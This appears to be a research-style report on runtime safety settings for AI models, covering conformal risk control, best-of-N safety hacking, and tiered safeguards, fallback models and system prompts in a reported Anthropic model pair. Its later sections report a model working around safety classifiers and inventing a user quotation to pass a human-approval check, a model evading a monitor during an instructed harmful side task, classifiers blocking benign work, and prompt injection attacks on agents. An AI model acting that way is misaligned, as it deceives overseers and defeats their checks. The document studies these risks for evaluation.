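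A floor built as a filter does not protect a model that people download and run themselves, such as Gemma. On the developer's own servers, the floor is harder for customers to weaken than a rule written in the prompt, but its mistakes are also harder to correct. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) used several models to label 600 texts for signs of a mental health crisis. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned nothing for 14 of them, or 2.3%, because an internal filter flagged them as prohibited content. Although the work was plainly research, Google classes that filter as non-configurable, so the researchers could not loosen it.

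## Conformal Arbitrage: choosing a setting with a statistical guarantee

In *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the operator states how much harm is acceptable, and a calibration procedure finds the least cautious setting that stays within that limit. With a preference weight or a filter threshold, by contrast, the operator picks the setting first and a tester then measures the harm. The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that future requests resemble the calibration data, and it covers harm only as measured by the system's own safety scorer.

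### How the system picks its threshold

The system combines a primary model, which aims to be helpful, with a more cautious guardian, which can be another model or a human expert. Each request x comes with a fixed list of possible answers. The primary model gives each answer a a helpfulness score p(x, a), and the guardian gives it a safety score g(x, a). The system then makes a shortlist of the answers whose primary scores are within a margin τ of the highest:

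C_τ(x) = { a : p(x, a) ≥ (highest primary score) − τ }.

If the shortlist contains only one answer, the system returns it without using the guardian. Otherwise, it returns the shortlisted answer with the highest guardian score. Suppose the primary model scores two answers 0.9 and 0.6. With τ = 0.2, only the first makes the shortlist, and the system returns it however dangerous it is. With τ = 0.4, both make the shortlist, and the system returns the one with the higher guardian score. The margin τ is the runtime setting, and a larger τ makes the system more cautious.

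Overman and Bayati define the loss on a request as

L(τ) = (highest guardian score on the full list) − (highest guardian score on the shortlist).

Raising τ can only add answers to the shortlist, so it can never increase the loss. As with nested filter thresholds, this follows from the design and needs no measurement. The same reasoning might not hold for a fallback model, which writes a new answer, but the guardian only chooses among answers already on the list.

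The loss is measured relative to the other answers on the list, though, so if all of them are equally dangerous, the loss is zero whichever one the system returns. Limiting the loss limits harm only if the list always includes a harmless answer, such as a refusal.

To set τ, the developer collects both models' scores on n calibration requests. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a risk budget α, the rule picks the smallest τ that satisfies

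( L₁(τ) + L₂(τ) + … + L_n(τ) + 1 ) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the next request, on the assumption that it goes as badly as possible. Writing τ̂ for the chosen margin, the guarantee is that the expected loss on the next request stays within the budget:

E[ L_{n+1}(τ̂) ] ≤ α.

### What the guarantee means

The rule applies the method introduced in "Conformal Risk Control" (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). The paper's proof assumes that the calibration requests and the next request are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption.

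If the developer already knew the loss on the next request, they could choose τ′, the smallest margin at which the average loss over all n + 1 requests is at most α. By exchangeability, the next request is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at τ′ is at most α. The actual rule assumes the next request has the largest possible loss, so it picks a margin at least as large as τ′. Because a larger margin never increases the loss, the expected loss at the chosen margin is also at most α. This step fails if the loss isn't monotone. The proof also requires a most cautious setting that keeps the loss at or below α on every request. Conformal Arbitrage has one, because a large enough τ lets the guardian choose from the whole list.

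The guarantee is weaker than a confidence bound. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the expectation is taken over both the random choice of calibration data and the next request. The guarantee therefore holds on average over repetitions of the whole procedure, and a single calibration can produce a system that exceeds the budget.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 0.1%. If no calibration request produces a harmful response, the rule is met when 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.001, so 999 requests are enough. By the 3/n rule, 999 tests without a harmful response give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3%. An auditor judging one deployed system needs the confidence bound, and bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such tests.

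### The test on PKU-SafeRLHF

PKU-SafeRLHF is a dataset of about 90,000 prompts, each with two responses. Annotators marked which response was more helpful and which was safer, and graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 3. Overman and Bayati kept the 3,552 examples where the two severity grades differed and the more helpful response wasn't the safer one. The primary model was GPT-4.1, instructed to score helpfulness and ignore safety. The guardian was a simple rule that picked the response with the lower severity grade. In each of 30 trials, the researchers calibrated τ on 500 examples and tested it on 500 others.

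| Policy | Average excess severity | Chose the more helpful response | Used the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model alone | 0.676 | 51.9% | 0% |
| Budget of 0.6 | 0.571 | 47.5% | 19.0% |
| Budget of 0.4 | 0.379 | 39.3% | 51.8% |
| Budget of 0.3 | 0.245 | 32.5% | 71.7% |
| Budget of 0.1 | 0.080 | 21.4% | 91.8% |
| Guardian alone | 0 | 15.6% | 100% |

Excess severity is the grade of the chosen response minus the grade of the safer one. Its average stayed within every budget, as the theory predicts. At a budget of 0.4, however, the standard deviation across trials was 0.064, so if the results followed a bell curve, about a third of the trials exceeded the budget.

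The system also chose the more helpful response 1.2 to 3.7 percentage points more often than random switching between the two policies would have at the same severity. GPT-4.1's helpfulness scores, used alone, agreed with the annotators on these examples about as often as a coin flip would, which may explain why the gain is small.

The main limit of the experiment is that the guardian had access to the severity grades. New requests don't come with grades, so a real guardian would have to estimate severity and would sometimes be wrong. The guarantee would then apply to the guardian's scores, and the true harm could be higher. The grades themselves also seem to have been imperfect. The researchers had excluded examples where the safer response was also the more helpful one, so the guardian alone should have scored 0% in the third column. It scored 15.6%, probably because the severity grades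 sometimes conflicted with the annotators' direct choice of the safer response.

A budget in units of severity is also hard to translate into a harm rate. An average of 0.1 could mean that one response in ten was one grade worse than the alternative, or that one in thirty was three grades worse. Finally, the method has only worked on multiple-choice tasks so far, and Overman and Bayati say that open-ended text would need a loss designed for it.

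### Requests that differ from the calibration data

People trying to get harmful answers choose their prompts deliberately, so the calibration set may not represent them. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) tested a classifier that sorts prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier was right on 78.5% of ordinary prompts but only 59.1% of adversarial ones. A threshold calibrated on the ordinary prompts would therefore reflect the wrong error rate for adversarial ones.

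The damage isn't always severe. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a detector for attacks spread over several messages, used ten attack strategies for calibration and three different ones for testing. Its guarantee mostly held, with occasional failures that depended on the underlying classifier. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) ran a harsher test, using 16 sets of medical and mathematical questions in deliberately unfavorable orders. Conformal risk control broke its limit in four sets and never acted in nine others, so it failed in four of the seven sets where it acted.

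A developer can recalibrate when a new attack appears, but the guarantee doesn't cover the period before the recalibration. The counting test for a fixed policy has the same weakness.

### When harm isn't monotone in the setting

Conformal risk control can let an operator set the risk budget at runtime. *CORA* (2026) does this for AI agents that operate a phone. The agent proposes actions, a second model scores their risk, and the system carries out those that score below a threshold. A budget of 0.01 is supposed to limit harmful actions to at most 1% on average, which makes it easier to interpret than a preference weight of 0.7.

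However, the guarantee counts harmful actions as a share of all *proposed* actions. If the system executes only half the proposals, up to 2% of executed actions could be harmful. Calibrating on the share of executed actions would be harder because that share isn't monotone, like the harmful share of responses a content filter delivers.

Nobody has shown that the harm rate is monotone for preference weights or written policies. Angelopoulos and his co-authors prove that, without monotonicity, the expected loss under their rule can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. This can happen because each unsafe setting has a chance of passing by luck. Suppose a model has 21 settings and a harm limit of 1%. The most cautious setting never produces harm, and the other 20 have a true harm rate of 2% each. With 299 calibration prompts, the rule accepts any setting that produces at most two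 harmful responses. Each unsafe setting passes about 6% of the time. If the results at different settings are independent, at least one of the 20 passes about 72% of the time, and the expected harm rate is about 1.4%.

One remedy is to count a prompt as harmful at a given setting if it produces harm there *or at any more cautious setting*. This makes the loss monotone by definition, but the developer has to run each prompt at many settings, and the result is useful only if the true loss is already close to monotone.

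Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, instead leave the rule alone and bound how far it can exceed the budget. For m settings and n calibration prompts, with a loss between 0 and 1, the expected excess is at most

√( ln(2m) / 2n ) + 1 / ( 2√( 2n ln(2m) ) ),

provided that the most cautious setting has an expected loss within the budget. With 100 settings and 10,000 prompts this is 0.018, which is tolerable when the budget is 0.2. For rare harms it is far too loose. Keeping the excess below 0.1 percentage points with 21 settings would take about 2.4 million prompts, each run at every setting. The formula ignores how little the loss varies when harm is rare, and the researchers also derive bounds that take this into account.

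*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the guarantee nearly holds if adding or removing one calibration example barely changes the risk at the chosen setting. This condition can fail when the harm rate comes close to the limit at two distant settings, because one example may then move the choice from one setting to the other.

### Learn then Test

Monotonicity is unnecessary if the developer tests each setting separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, start by assuming that each setting is unsafe. For the setting w_j, the hypothesis is

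H_j: h(w_j) > α.

The tester calculates a p-value, an upper limit on the chance of results at least this good if the hypothesis were true. For n tests with no harmful response, it is (1 − α)ⁿ. If the p-value is small enough, the tester rejects the hypothesis and certifies the setting. With a suitable cut-off, the chance that the certified list contains any unsafe setting is at most δ, usually 5% or 10%. The operator can then choose any setting on the list, even the one that scored best for helpfulness on the same data.

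This is a confidence statement about one calibration, which is closer to what an auditor needs than an average over many calibrations. It still depends on representative data. On the unfavorable question orders in *Conformal Selective Acting*, Learn then Test exceeded its limit in four of the six cases where it acted.

### The cost of certifying 21 settings

Consider a preference weight that an operator can set from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 21 settings. A developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.1%, and no test produces a harmful response. The number of tests depends on the claim:

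| Claim | Tests at each setting | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 settings are safe, and the harm rate is known to be monotone | 3,000, at the loosest setting only | 3,000 |
| All 21 settings are safe, and nothing is known about their order | 3,000 | 63,000 |
| Every setting on a list of those that passed is safe | 6,040 | 127,000 |

Knowing that the harm rate is monotone reduces the work by a factor of 21.

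The claim about all 21 settings needs no correction for making 21 tests. If the claim is false, at least one setting has a harm rate above 0.1%. The developer can make the false claim only if that setting passes its own test, and the chance of this is at most 5%. Requiring the other 20 settings to pass as well can only lower that chance. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger and Hsu (1996) discuss its use in bioequivalence trials, which check whether two versions of a drug act alike in the body.

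Publishing a list of every setting that passes needs a stricter test, because each unsafe setting is another chance of a false entry. If all 21 settings had harm rates just above the limit and the results were independent, at least one would pass about 66% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the 21 settings, so each must pass at 0.05/21, or about 0.24%. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05/21 gives about 6,040 tests per setting. The correction remains valid when the results are not independent, so the developer can use the same prompts at every setting.

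The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the same distinction in its October 2022 guidance on clinical trials with several endpoints. A trial needs a correction for multiple testing when success on any one endpoint is enough, but not when it must succeed on all of them. The FDA also warns that requiring success on every endpoint makes a good drug more likely to fail. If a trial has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent endpoints, it has a 64% chance of success on both.

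With 21 settings this problem is severe. If the true harm rate at every setting were 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, each setting would have about a 74% chance of producing no harmful responses in 3,000 tests. The chance that all 21 would do so is only about 0.2%, so the developer would almost certainly fail to certify a model that comfortably met the standard. With the larger Bonferroni tests, about 11 of the 21 settings would pass on average, and the developer could release the model at one of those.

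A better design allows for a few harmful responses. With 10,000 tests per setting, a setting can produce up to four harmful responses and still meet a 95% bound of 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.01% at every setting, the chance that all 21 pass would be about 93%. This design takes 210,000 tests in total, which is probably a more realistic number to plan for than 63,000.

A developer can also publish a partial list without the Bonferroni correction by fixing the order of testing in advance. The tester might start at the most cautious weight, test each setting at the ordinary 5% level, and stop at the first failure. The list can include an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe setting in the order passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. This requires 3,000 tests per setting, or at most 63,000 in total.

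The guarantee holds even if the order doesn't match the true order of harm. A bad order only makes testing stop early, which leaves good settings uncertified. If every setting had a true harm rate of 0.01%, the tester would certify only about three on average before one failed by chance, so larger tests that tolerate a few harmful responses help here too. The tester must choose the order without looking at the test results, but can use separate pilot data to guide the choice, which would suit written policies because they have no natural order.

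Developers of language-model tools already use both approaches. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses conformal risk control for its single hallucination threshold and a fixed testing order for omissions, which depend on two settings.

### Safety hacking: more candidates, weaker filter

These guarantees describe the system as tested. In some systems, the number of candidate answers is also a runtime setting, though few people would think of it as a safety control. In constrained best-of-N sampling, the system draws N responses, discards those that a safety model scores below a threshold, and returns the remaining one with the highest reward. A larger N uses more computing power and usually gives a higher reward score.

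Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that drawing more candidates can also increase harm. Safety models are imperfect, so some unsafe responses pass the filter. If the reward model scores those responses highly, drawing more candidates gives the system more chances to find one and return it. The researchers call this safety hacking, although it can happen without an attacker.

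Suppose 1% of all responses are unsafe, pass the filter, and have a higher reward score than any safe response. The system returns one of them whenever at least one appears among the N candidates, which has probability

1 − 0.99ᴺ.

That is 1% for a single candidate, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. The filter makes the same proportion of mistakes however many candidates there are, so measuring its average accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. The result depends on whether safe or unsafe responses dominate among the very highest rewards.

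In a simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The reward model's errors were five times as large for the unsafe responses that passed as for the safe ones. The share of unsafe answers rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the responses that passed kept the share near 2.3%, so ranking by reward caused the increase.

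The effect was much smaller with a real language model. Wachi and his co-authors drew 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, ranked them with a reward model from the Safe RLHF project, and used a separate classifier to label which were unsafe. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With a different reward model, Skywork, and everything else the same, the share fell instead, to 6.8%. So the harm rate can rise or fall as N grows, and a tester can't predict which from the filter alone.

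These percentages exclude prompts for which no candidate passed the filter. Such prompts are rarer at larger N, so more prompts get an answer. If fewer than about three quarters of prompts got an answer at N = 1 and nearly all did at N = 256, the harm rate per request would have risen even with Skywork.

The nested-threshold argument for filters also fails under best-of-N selection. Suppose a strict filter passes an unsafe response with a reward of 0.8 and rejects a safe one with a reward of 0.9. A looser filter admits the safe response, which is then selected because its reward is higher. The strictest threshold is therefore not always the safest, and a test at the loosest threshold no longer gives an upper bound for the others.

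Conformal Arbitrage could have a similar weakness if its guardian were a learned model. Raising τ puts more answers on the shortlist, and the guardian then picks the one it scores as safest. With many candidates, that may be a dangerous answer that the guardian wrongly scores as safe. Because the guardian's scores define the loss, the loss would still fall as τ rose, even if the true harm went up. The experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF couldn't reveal this, because it had only two responses per prompt and a guardian that used the severity grades. A developer could calibrate against human judgments of harm instead, but that loss might not be monotone, so the developer would need Learn then Test.

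Wachi and his co-authors propose limiting how strongly the system favors high rewards. Let κ be the unsafe share of the responses that pass the filter, and let C measure how far the selection departs from a random choice among them, with C = 1 for a purely random choice. The unsafe share of returned answers is then at most

κ + √( (C − 1) κ (1 − κ) ),

however large N is. With κ = 1% and C = 2, this is about 11%. The limit prevents the extreme results of the simulation, but it does nothing about unsafe responses that have already passed the filter. It can even make things worse when the reward model favors safe answers. With Skywork at N = 256, the researchers' own limited method returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N.

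A tester who counts harmful responses has to use the N that customers will get, because finding none with one candidate is no evidence about the results with 256 candidates.

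## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one model released under two levels of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards in those areas, and only customers Anthropic has vetted can use it. The runtime setting here is an access tier, which Anthropic chooses for each customer. A tier bundles several other settings, so a tester has to find out what they are.

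Anthropic has kept this arrangement through two updates. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November versions are again the same underlying model, and organizations can apply for Mythos through verification programs for life sciences and cybersecurity. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the safeguards as the only difference. The effects of the safeguards are easiest to see in the previous version, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its September report on testing them, compares several configurations of the same weights.

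### Classifiers and the fallback model

Fable's extra safeguards are classifiers that look for dangerous requests. For cybersecurity, Anthropic uses two stages. A probe first screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, and anything that looks cyber-related goes to a second language model. The results from both stages determine whether the conversation is blocked.

On most interfaces, Fable passes flagged requests to a fallback model instead of refusing them. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic named Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback and promised to tell users whenever it was used. With Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 handles requests flagged for cybersecurity, and the newer Opus 5 handles those flagged for biology or AI development.

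Anthropic reported in June that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Safety tests contain far more suspicious material than ordinary use, so they trigger the fallback to Opus 4.8, an older model, much more often. In one coding test of Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests. *Claude Fable 5*, an article by the security company CovertSwarm, points out that testers who ask for anything resembling offensive security work frequently get an answer from Opus 4.8. A test result labelled "Fable" can therefore mostly reflect the behaviour of Opus 4.8.

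The classifiers also block harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and attributes the gap to cyber safeguards interrupting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic accepts that the classifiers will block some benign uses and says it chose a wide safety margin because the model is so capable.

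There are also more than two levels. Under Anthropic's June plan, cybersecurity partners got a version without the cyber safeguards, and selected biologists got one without the biology safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. Neither version is more permissive overall. The worst-case setting for cyberattacks may be one of the safest for biological misuse, so a tester has to look for the worst case separately in each area.

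### Which configuration Anthropic tested for which risk

Anthropic chose the configuration to suit each question:

| Question | Configuration of version 5.1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can it help make biological or chemical weapons? | Final Mythos, and an earlier version without harmlessness training | Refusals would make the model look less capable than it is |
| Can it carry out cyberattacks? | Mythos with all safeguards off | Shows the underlying capability |
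| Can people get past the cyber safeguards? | Fable with its classifiers | These are the safeguards in question |
| Does it answer harmful requests? | The shared model without classifiers, with and without a system prompt | Shows the effect of training and of the prompt |
| Can outsiders hijack it while it works for a user? | Fable with classifiers and fallback | Most people use this version |
| Does it misbehave in simulated situations? | Mostly Mythos, with a smaller test of both versions behind classifiers | The main focus is the model itself |

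Anthropic tested the least restricted version for dangerous capabilities. Both tiers share the same weights, so one set of capability tests covers both. If the model can't complete a dangerous task with every safeguard off, adding a classifier won't give it the ability. The fallback models need their own tests, but Anthropic had already released and tested them.

Anthropic published no cyber capability scores for Fable 5.1 because its classifiers fired so consistently on those tests that it performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. This reasoning applies to someone who asks openly, but people seeking harm will try to disguise what they want. Two outside firms therefore tested Fable 5.1's safeguards with more than 13,000 requests. Neither got a working attack from Fable alone, though one got a few by combining Fable's answers with a weaker model's work. The 3/n rule can't give an upper confidence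 bound here, because the testers adapted their requests as they went.

The names don't reliably identify a configuration. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one passage as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones. In one experiment, it ran "Mythos 5.1" with every classifier except those for cybersecurity. An auditor would need a list of the components switched on for each result.

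The safeguards also have to hold up against the model itself. When Anthropic monitored internal use, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of completions, Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers to finish a task. In one case the model met a requirement for human approval by inventing a quotation from the user.

### Whether the same weights mean the same alignment

Alignment here means how well a model avoids misbehavior such as deceiving users or helping them cause harm. In June, Anthropic measured a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5, similar to Opus 4.8's. It reasoned that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because they share the same underlying model. But some answers Fable's users receive come from a different model, with different weights.

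Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 acknowledged that the main alignment results left out the effect of switching models. To fill part of this gap, Anthropic ran about 440 simulated investigations with the safeguards on. A second AI model played someone trying to misuse Fable 5, which fell back to Opus in over half of the conversations. Fable 5 seemed less open to misuse than Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6, which were also tested behind classifiers. The comparison didn't include Mythos 5 on its own, so it couldn't show whether Fable and Mythos were equally well aligned.

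In the September tests, Anthropic ran about 720 investigations on each of the two 5.1 configurations. An investigator model simulated the users and tools, and a judge model scored the behavior. Fable 5.1 with its fallback scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic attributes to the fallback models answering some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Adding the safeguard thus made the system as a whole slightly more likely to misbehave, which can happen in any filter system that uses a fallback.

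The two runs differed in more than the fallback, though:

| | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | On | Off |
| Other classifiers | On | On |
| After a flag | Another model may continue | The model cannot continue |

These differences bias the comparison in opposite directions. Without cyber classifiers, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on helping with forbidden cyberattacks, which would make Fable look better. But when a classifier blocked Mythos, the conversation ended and the model had no further chance to misbehave, whereas Fable's conversations could continue with a fallback model. This may explain some of Fable's apparent disadvantage. To isolate the effect of the fallback, Anthropic could run the same classifiers and compare three responses to a flag: ignoring it, stopping the conversation, and handing the conversation to another model.

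Anthropic replies that the fallback model, although less aligned, is also less capable of helping with harm. Whether this is enough depends on how much less capable it is. Suppose Mythos would help with 1% of flagged requests and the fallback helps with 3%. The fallback reduces total harm only if its harmful answers do, on average, less than a third as much damage as those from Mythos. The investigations can't show whether they do because, as Anthropic notes, scores this low mostly reflect willingness to give slight help, not the severity of the result.

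For cybersecurity, the reply is fairly convincing. Anthropic found in June that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, and Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on the same kind of work. The gap in biology looks smaller. On a test of practical virology knowledge, Anthropic measured 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 and 0.55 for Opus 5, its biology fallback. However, Opus 5 behaved slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in the main alignment tests, so it may not be more willing to help. Most of the regression probably came from Opus 4.8.

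If so, the June inference may have been roughly right when Anthropic made it, because Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were similarly aligned at the time. Anthropic then improved the main model and kept the same cyber fallback. A tester has to measure the whole system again whenever either model changes.

### Fallback and hijacked agents

The reply about capability doesn't help when the harm falls on the user. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email telling the agent to forward private messages. An agent that follows the instruction can cause this harm without any advanced hacking skill.

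Anthropic recorded which model was answering when such attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If the fallback handles a share q of the attempts, the overall success rate is

(1 − q) × (rate when Fable answers) + q × (rate when the fallback answers).

The table applies this to five tests, all without Anthropic's additional defenses against prompt injection. The figures marked "about" follow from Anthropic's published totals.

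| Test | Share handled by fallback | Attacks that succeeded against the fallback | Attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark from public competitions | 23% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Coding, earlier automated attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | about 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Controlling a computer's screen | 10% | about 0.4% | about 0.04% |
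| Using a web browser | 16% | about 12% | about 0.9% |

The first row shows no sign that the fallback is weaker, but it rests on a single successful attack in 1,653 attempts. A true rate of about 0.3%, four times Fable's, would be compatible with that result. In the coding tests, every successful attack on the system went through Opus 4.8. In the browser test, 8 of the 29 successful attacks worked on Fable 5.1 itself, so paddo was wrong to conclude that every successful attack had gone through the fallback.

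The table is not a controlled comparison of two models, because the classifiers decided which requests went to which model, and the ones they flagged may have been harder to resist. The attacks were also better suited to older models. Gray Swan, which ran the coding tests, trained its attacker on earlier Claude models, and Anthropic developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, the version just before Opus 4.8. Still, the roughly 11% of browser attempts that went to Opus 4.8 accounted for 20 of the 29 successes, while the 5% that went to Opus 5 accounted for one. An outdated fallback seems to be the larger part of the problem.

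A safeguard designed to stop users from attacking others can make those users easier to attack. The attacker also has some influence over the setting, because the malicious text they write can affect whether the classifier fires. Testing only Fable's weights or only the classifiers would miss this.

Anthropic's other defenses made the attacks succeed less often. Probes that inspect incoming material for hidden instructions cut the stronger coding attacker's overall success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%. In the browser test, those probes and a second check on the agent's actions stopped all the attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

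### The product's system prompt

The system prompt is a separate setting that also has a large effect. Anthropic tested single requests in 16 areas of its usage policy and seven languages, with no production classifiers in place. One set of runs used the API without a system prompt, and the other used the system prompt of Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product.

| Model | Harmless responses, no prompt | Harmless responses, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, no prompt | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
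|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Adding the prompt cut Fable 5.1's harm rate from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about eleven. That change is twice as large as the gap between the best and worst models in the first column. Fable 5.1 has the highest harm rate of the four models without the prompt and nearly the lowest with it. A buyer who compared one company's API results with another's product results would learn very little about the models.

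The 5.33% includes many mild cases, and Anthropic graded strictly. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model often refused the main request but then gave related practical details. Many of those answers discouraged drug use but still counted as harmful. The prompt had larger effects in longer conversations on some sensitive topics. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout 60% of simulated conversations without the prompt and 94% with it.

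The number of needless refusals the prompt causes for each harmful answer it prevents depends on how many requests are harmful. At the measured rates, if 1,000 of a million requests were harmful and 100,000 were sensitive but harmless, the prompt would prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause about 340 needless refusals. With 10,000 harmful requests, it would prevent about 486 harmful answers and cause the same number of needless refusals.

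API customers write their own system prompts, and some of these make behavior worse, so running the model without one isn't necessarily the worst case. When Anthropic tested whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow a system prompt instructing it to make false claims, if it judged them low-harm. As with the written policies in Controllable Safety Alignment, a tester would have to search for the most harmful prompt that customers may use. Anthropic advises developers to add protective instructions, but developers can ignore this advice.

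### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with another new safeguard, aimed at people using it to build advanced AI models. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safety measures. The safeguard covered work such as designing machine learning chips or building the systems that train large models. At first, it reduced the model's effectiveness without the user's knowledge. A comment on the Hacker News discussion page *System Card* quotes the original wording: "these safeguards will not be visible to the user."

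Two days after the launch, Anthropic replaced this hidden safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model, in line with the other safeguards. Anthropic had disclosed from the start that it existed, but users couldn't see whether it had affected a particular answer.

A hidden safeguard is a serious obstacle for an outside tester. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of AI-development tasks, but a hidden safeguard triggers on half of them and lowers its success rate there to 20%. The tester measures 40% overall and can't tell whether the model is only moderately capable or a more capable model is being held back. If the safeguard later fails, or someone with different access avoids it, the tester will have underestimated the risk.

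With a visible fallback, the tester can at least record which answers came from the main model. If flagged and unflagged tasks were equally hard, the main model's success rate on the tasks it answered would be 60%. The tester could also ask the developer to rerun the flagged tasks with the safeguard off. Gray Swan's coding results depended on this kind of record. Without it, Fable 5.1 would have looked easy to hijack.

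Even a disclosed fallback can confuse people. paddo recounts that after Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and later restored it, many users believed the model had become less capable. An outside benchmarking firm took a day to establish that the weights hadn't changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. If the safeguard had quietly weakened Fable's own answers instead, the firm might not have been able to distinguish that from a less capable model.

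A hidden setting also undermines repeat testing. A developer could change it between two evaluations, and the second tester couldn't tell why the model's scores had changed. An auditor needs a log of when the safeguard triggered and a way to run the same requests without it. The auditor doesn't need every user to see each intervention, since some secrecy may make the safeguard harder to evade.

### Reasoning and other settings not sold as safety controls

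Many Claude models let users choose whether the model reasons at length before it answers. For these models, Anthropic pools the results with reasoning on and off. When users have only one mode, it reports results for that mode alone. Users of Fable 5.1 can't turn reasoning off, so its figures for harmful requests cover only responses with reasoning on.

The two modes may not behave alike, and pooling their results can hide the difference. In tests by Latif and colleagues, reasoning made every size of Qwen3 less safe. If a developer pools two settings equally, the worse one can have up to twice the pooled harm rate. Opus 5 offers both modes, and its pooled harm rate without a system prompt was 3.66%, so the rate for its worse mode could be anywhere from 3.66% to 7.32%. That mode could therefore have a higher harm rate than Fable 5.1, at 5.33%, even though Opus 5 looks safer in the published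 comparison.

For prompt injection, Anthropic reports the modes separately. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without the additional defenses:

| Test | Opus 5, reasoning on | Opus 5, off | Sonnet 5, reasoning on | Sonnet 5, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 3.61% | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 84.94% | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Controlling a computer's screen | 0.18% | 3.57% | 2.25% | 4.86% |

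Reasoning helped in four of the six comparisons and hurt in the other two. Sonnet 5's safer mode in the coding test changed when Gray Swan switched to a stronger attacker. With reasoning off, Opus 5 was about 20 times easier to hijack through a computer's screen, which an average of the two modes would have hidden. Opus 5's coding results are harder to interpret because a fallback model answered some of the requests, but Sonnet 5 had no fallback in the earlier coding test.

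These results don't contradict those of Latif and colleagues, who put direct questions to much smaller models. Together, the two sets of results suggest that neither mode can be labeled "safe" in general, because which one has the higher harm rate depends on the model, the type of attack and the other defenses in use.

A tester can also mislabel the mode. Gray Swan discovered that its earlier runs labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models had used reasoning. Anthropic had changed the API so that reasoning was on by default, and Gray Swan's software hadn't turned it off. Anthropic published corrected results in September. An auditor should therefore check which setting the system applied, ideally from the developer's logs, instead of relying on the tester's label.

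Reasoning can affect oversight too. In one test, Anthropic's researchers told Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task while another AI model watched for suspicious behavior. Mythos 5.1 escaped detection in about 22% of attempts with reasoning off and 13% with reasoning on. The monitor could read the reasoning, which may explain part of the difference. Because the researchers instructed the model to misbehave and searched for prompts that helped it do so, these rates measure its ability to evade detection, not how often it would attempt this on its own.

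Developers keep adding such options. Anthropic sells a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the ordinary price. If the mode only runs the same calculations faster, the harm rate shouldn't change. A tester could check this by running the same prompts in both modes, which would cost much less than repeating the whole safety evaluation.

### Separate safeguards or separate weights

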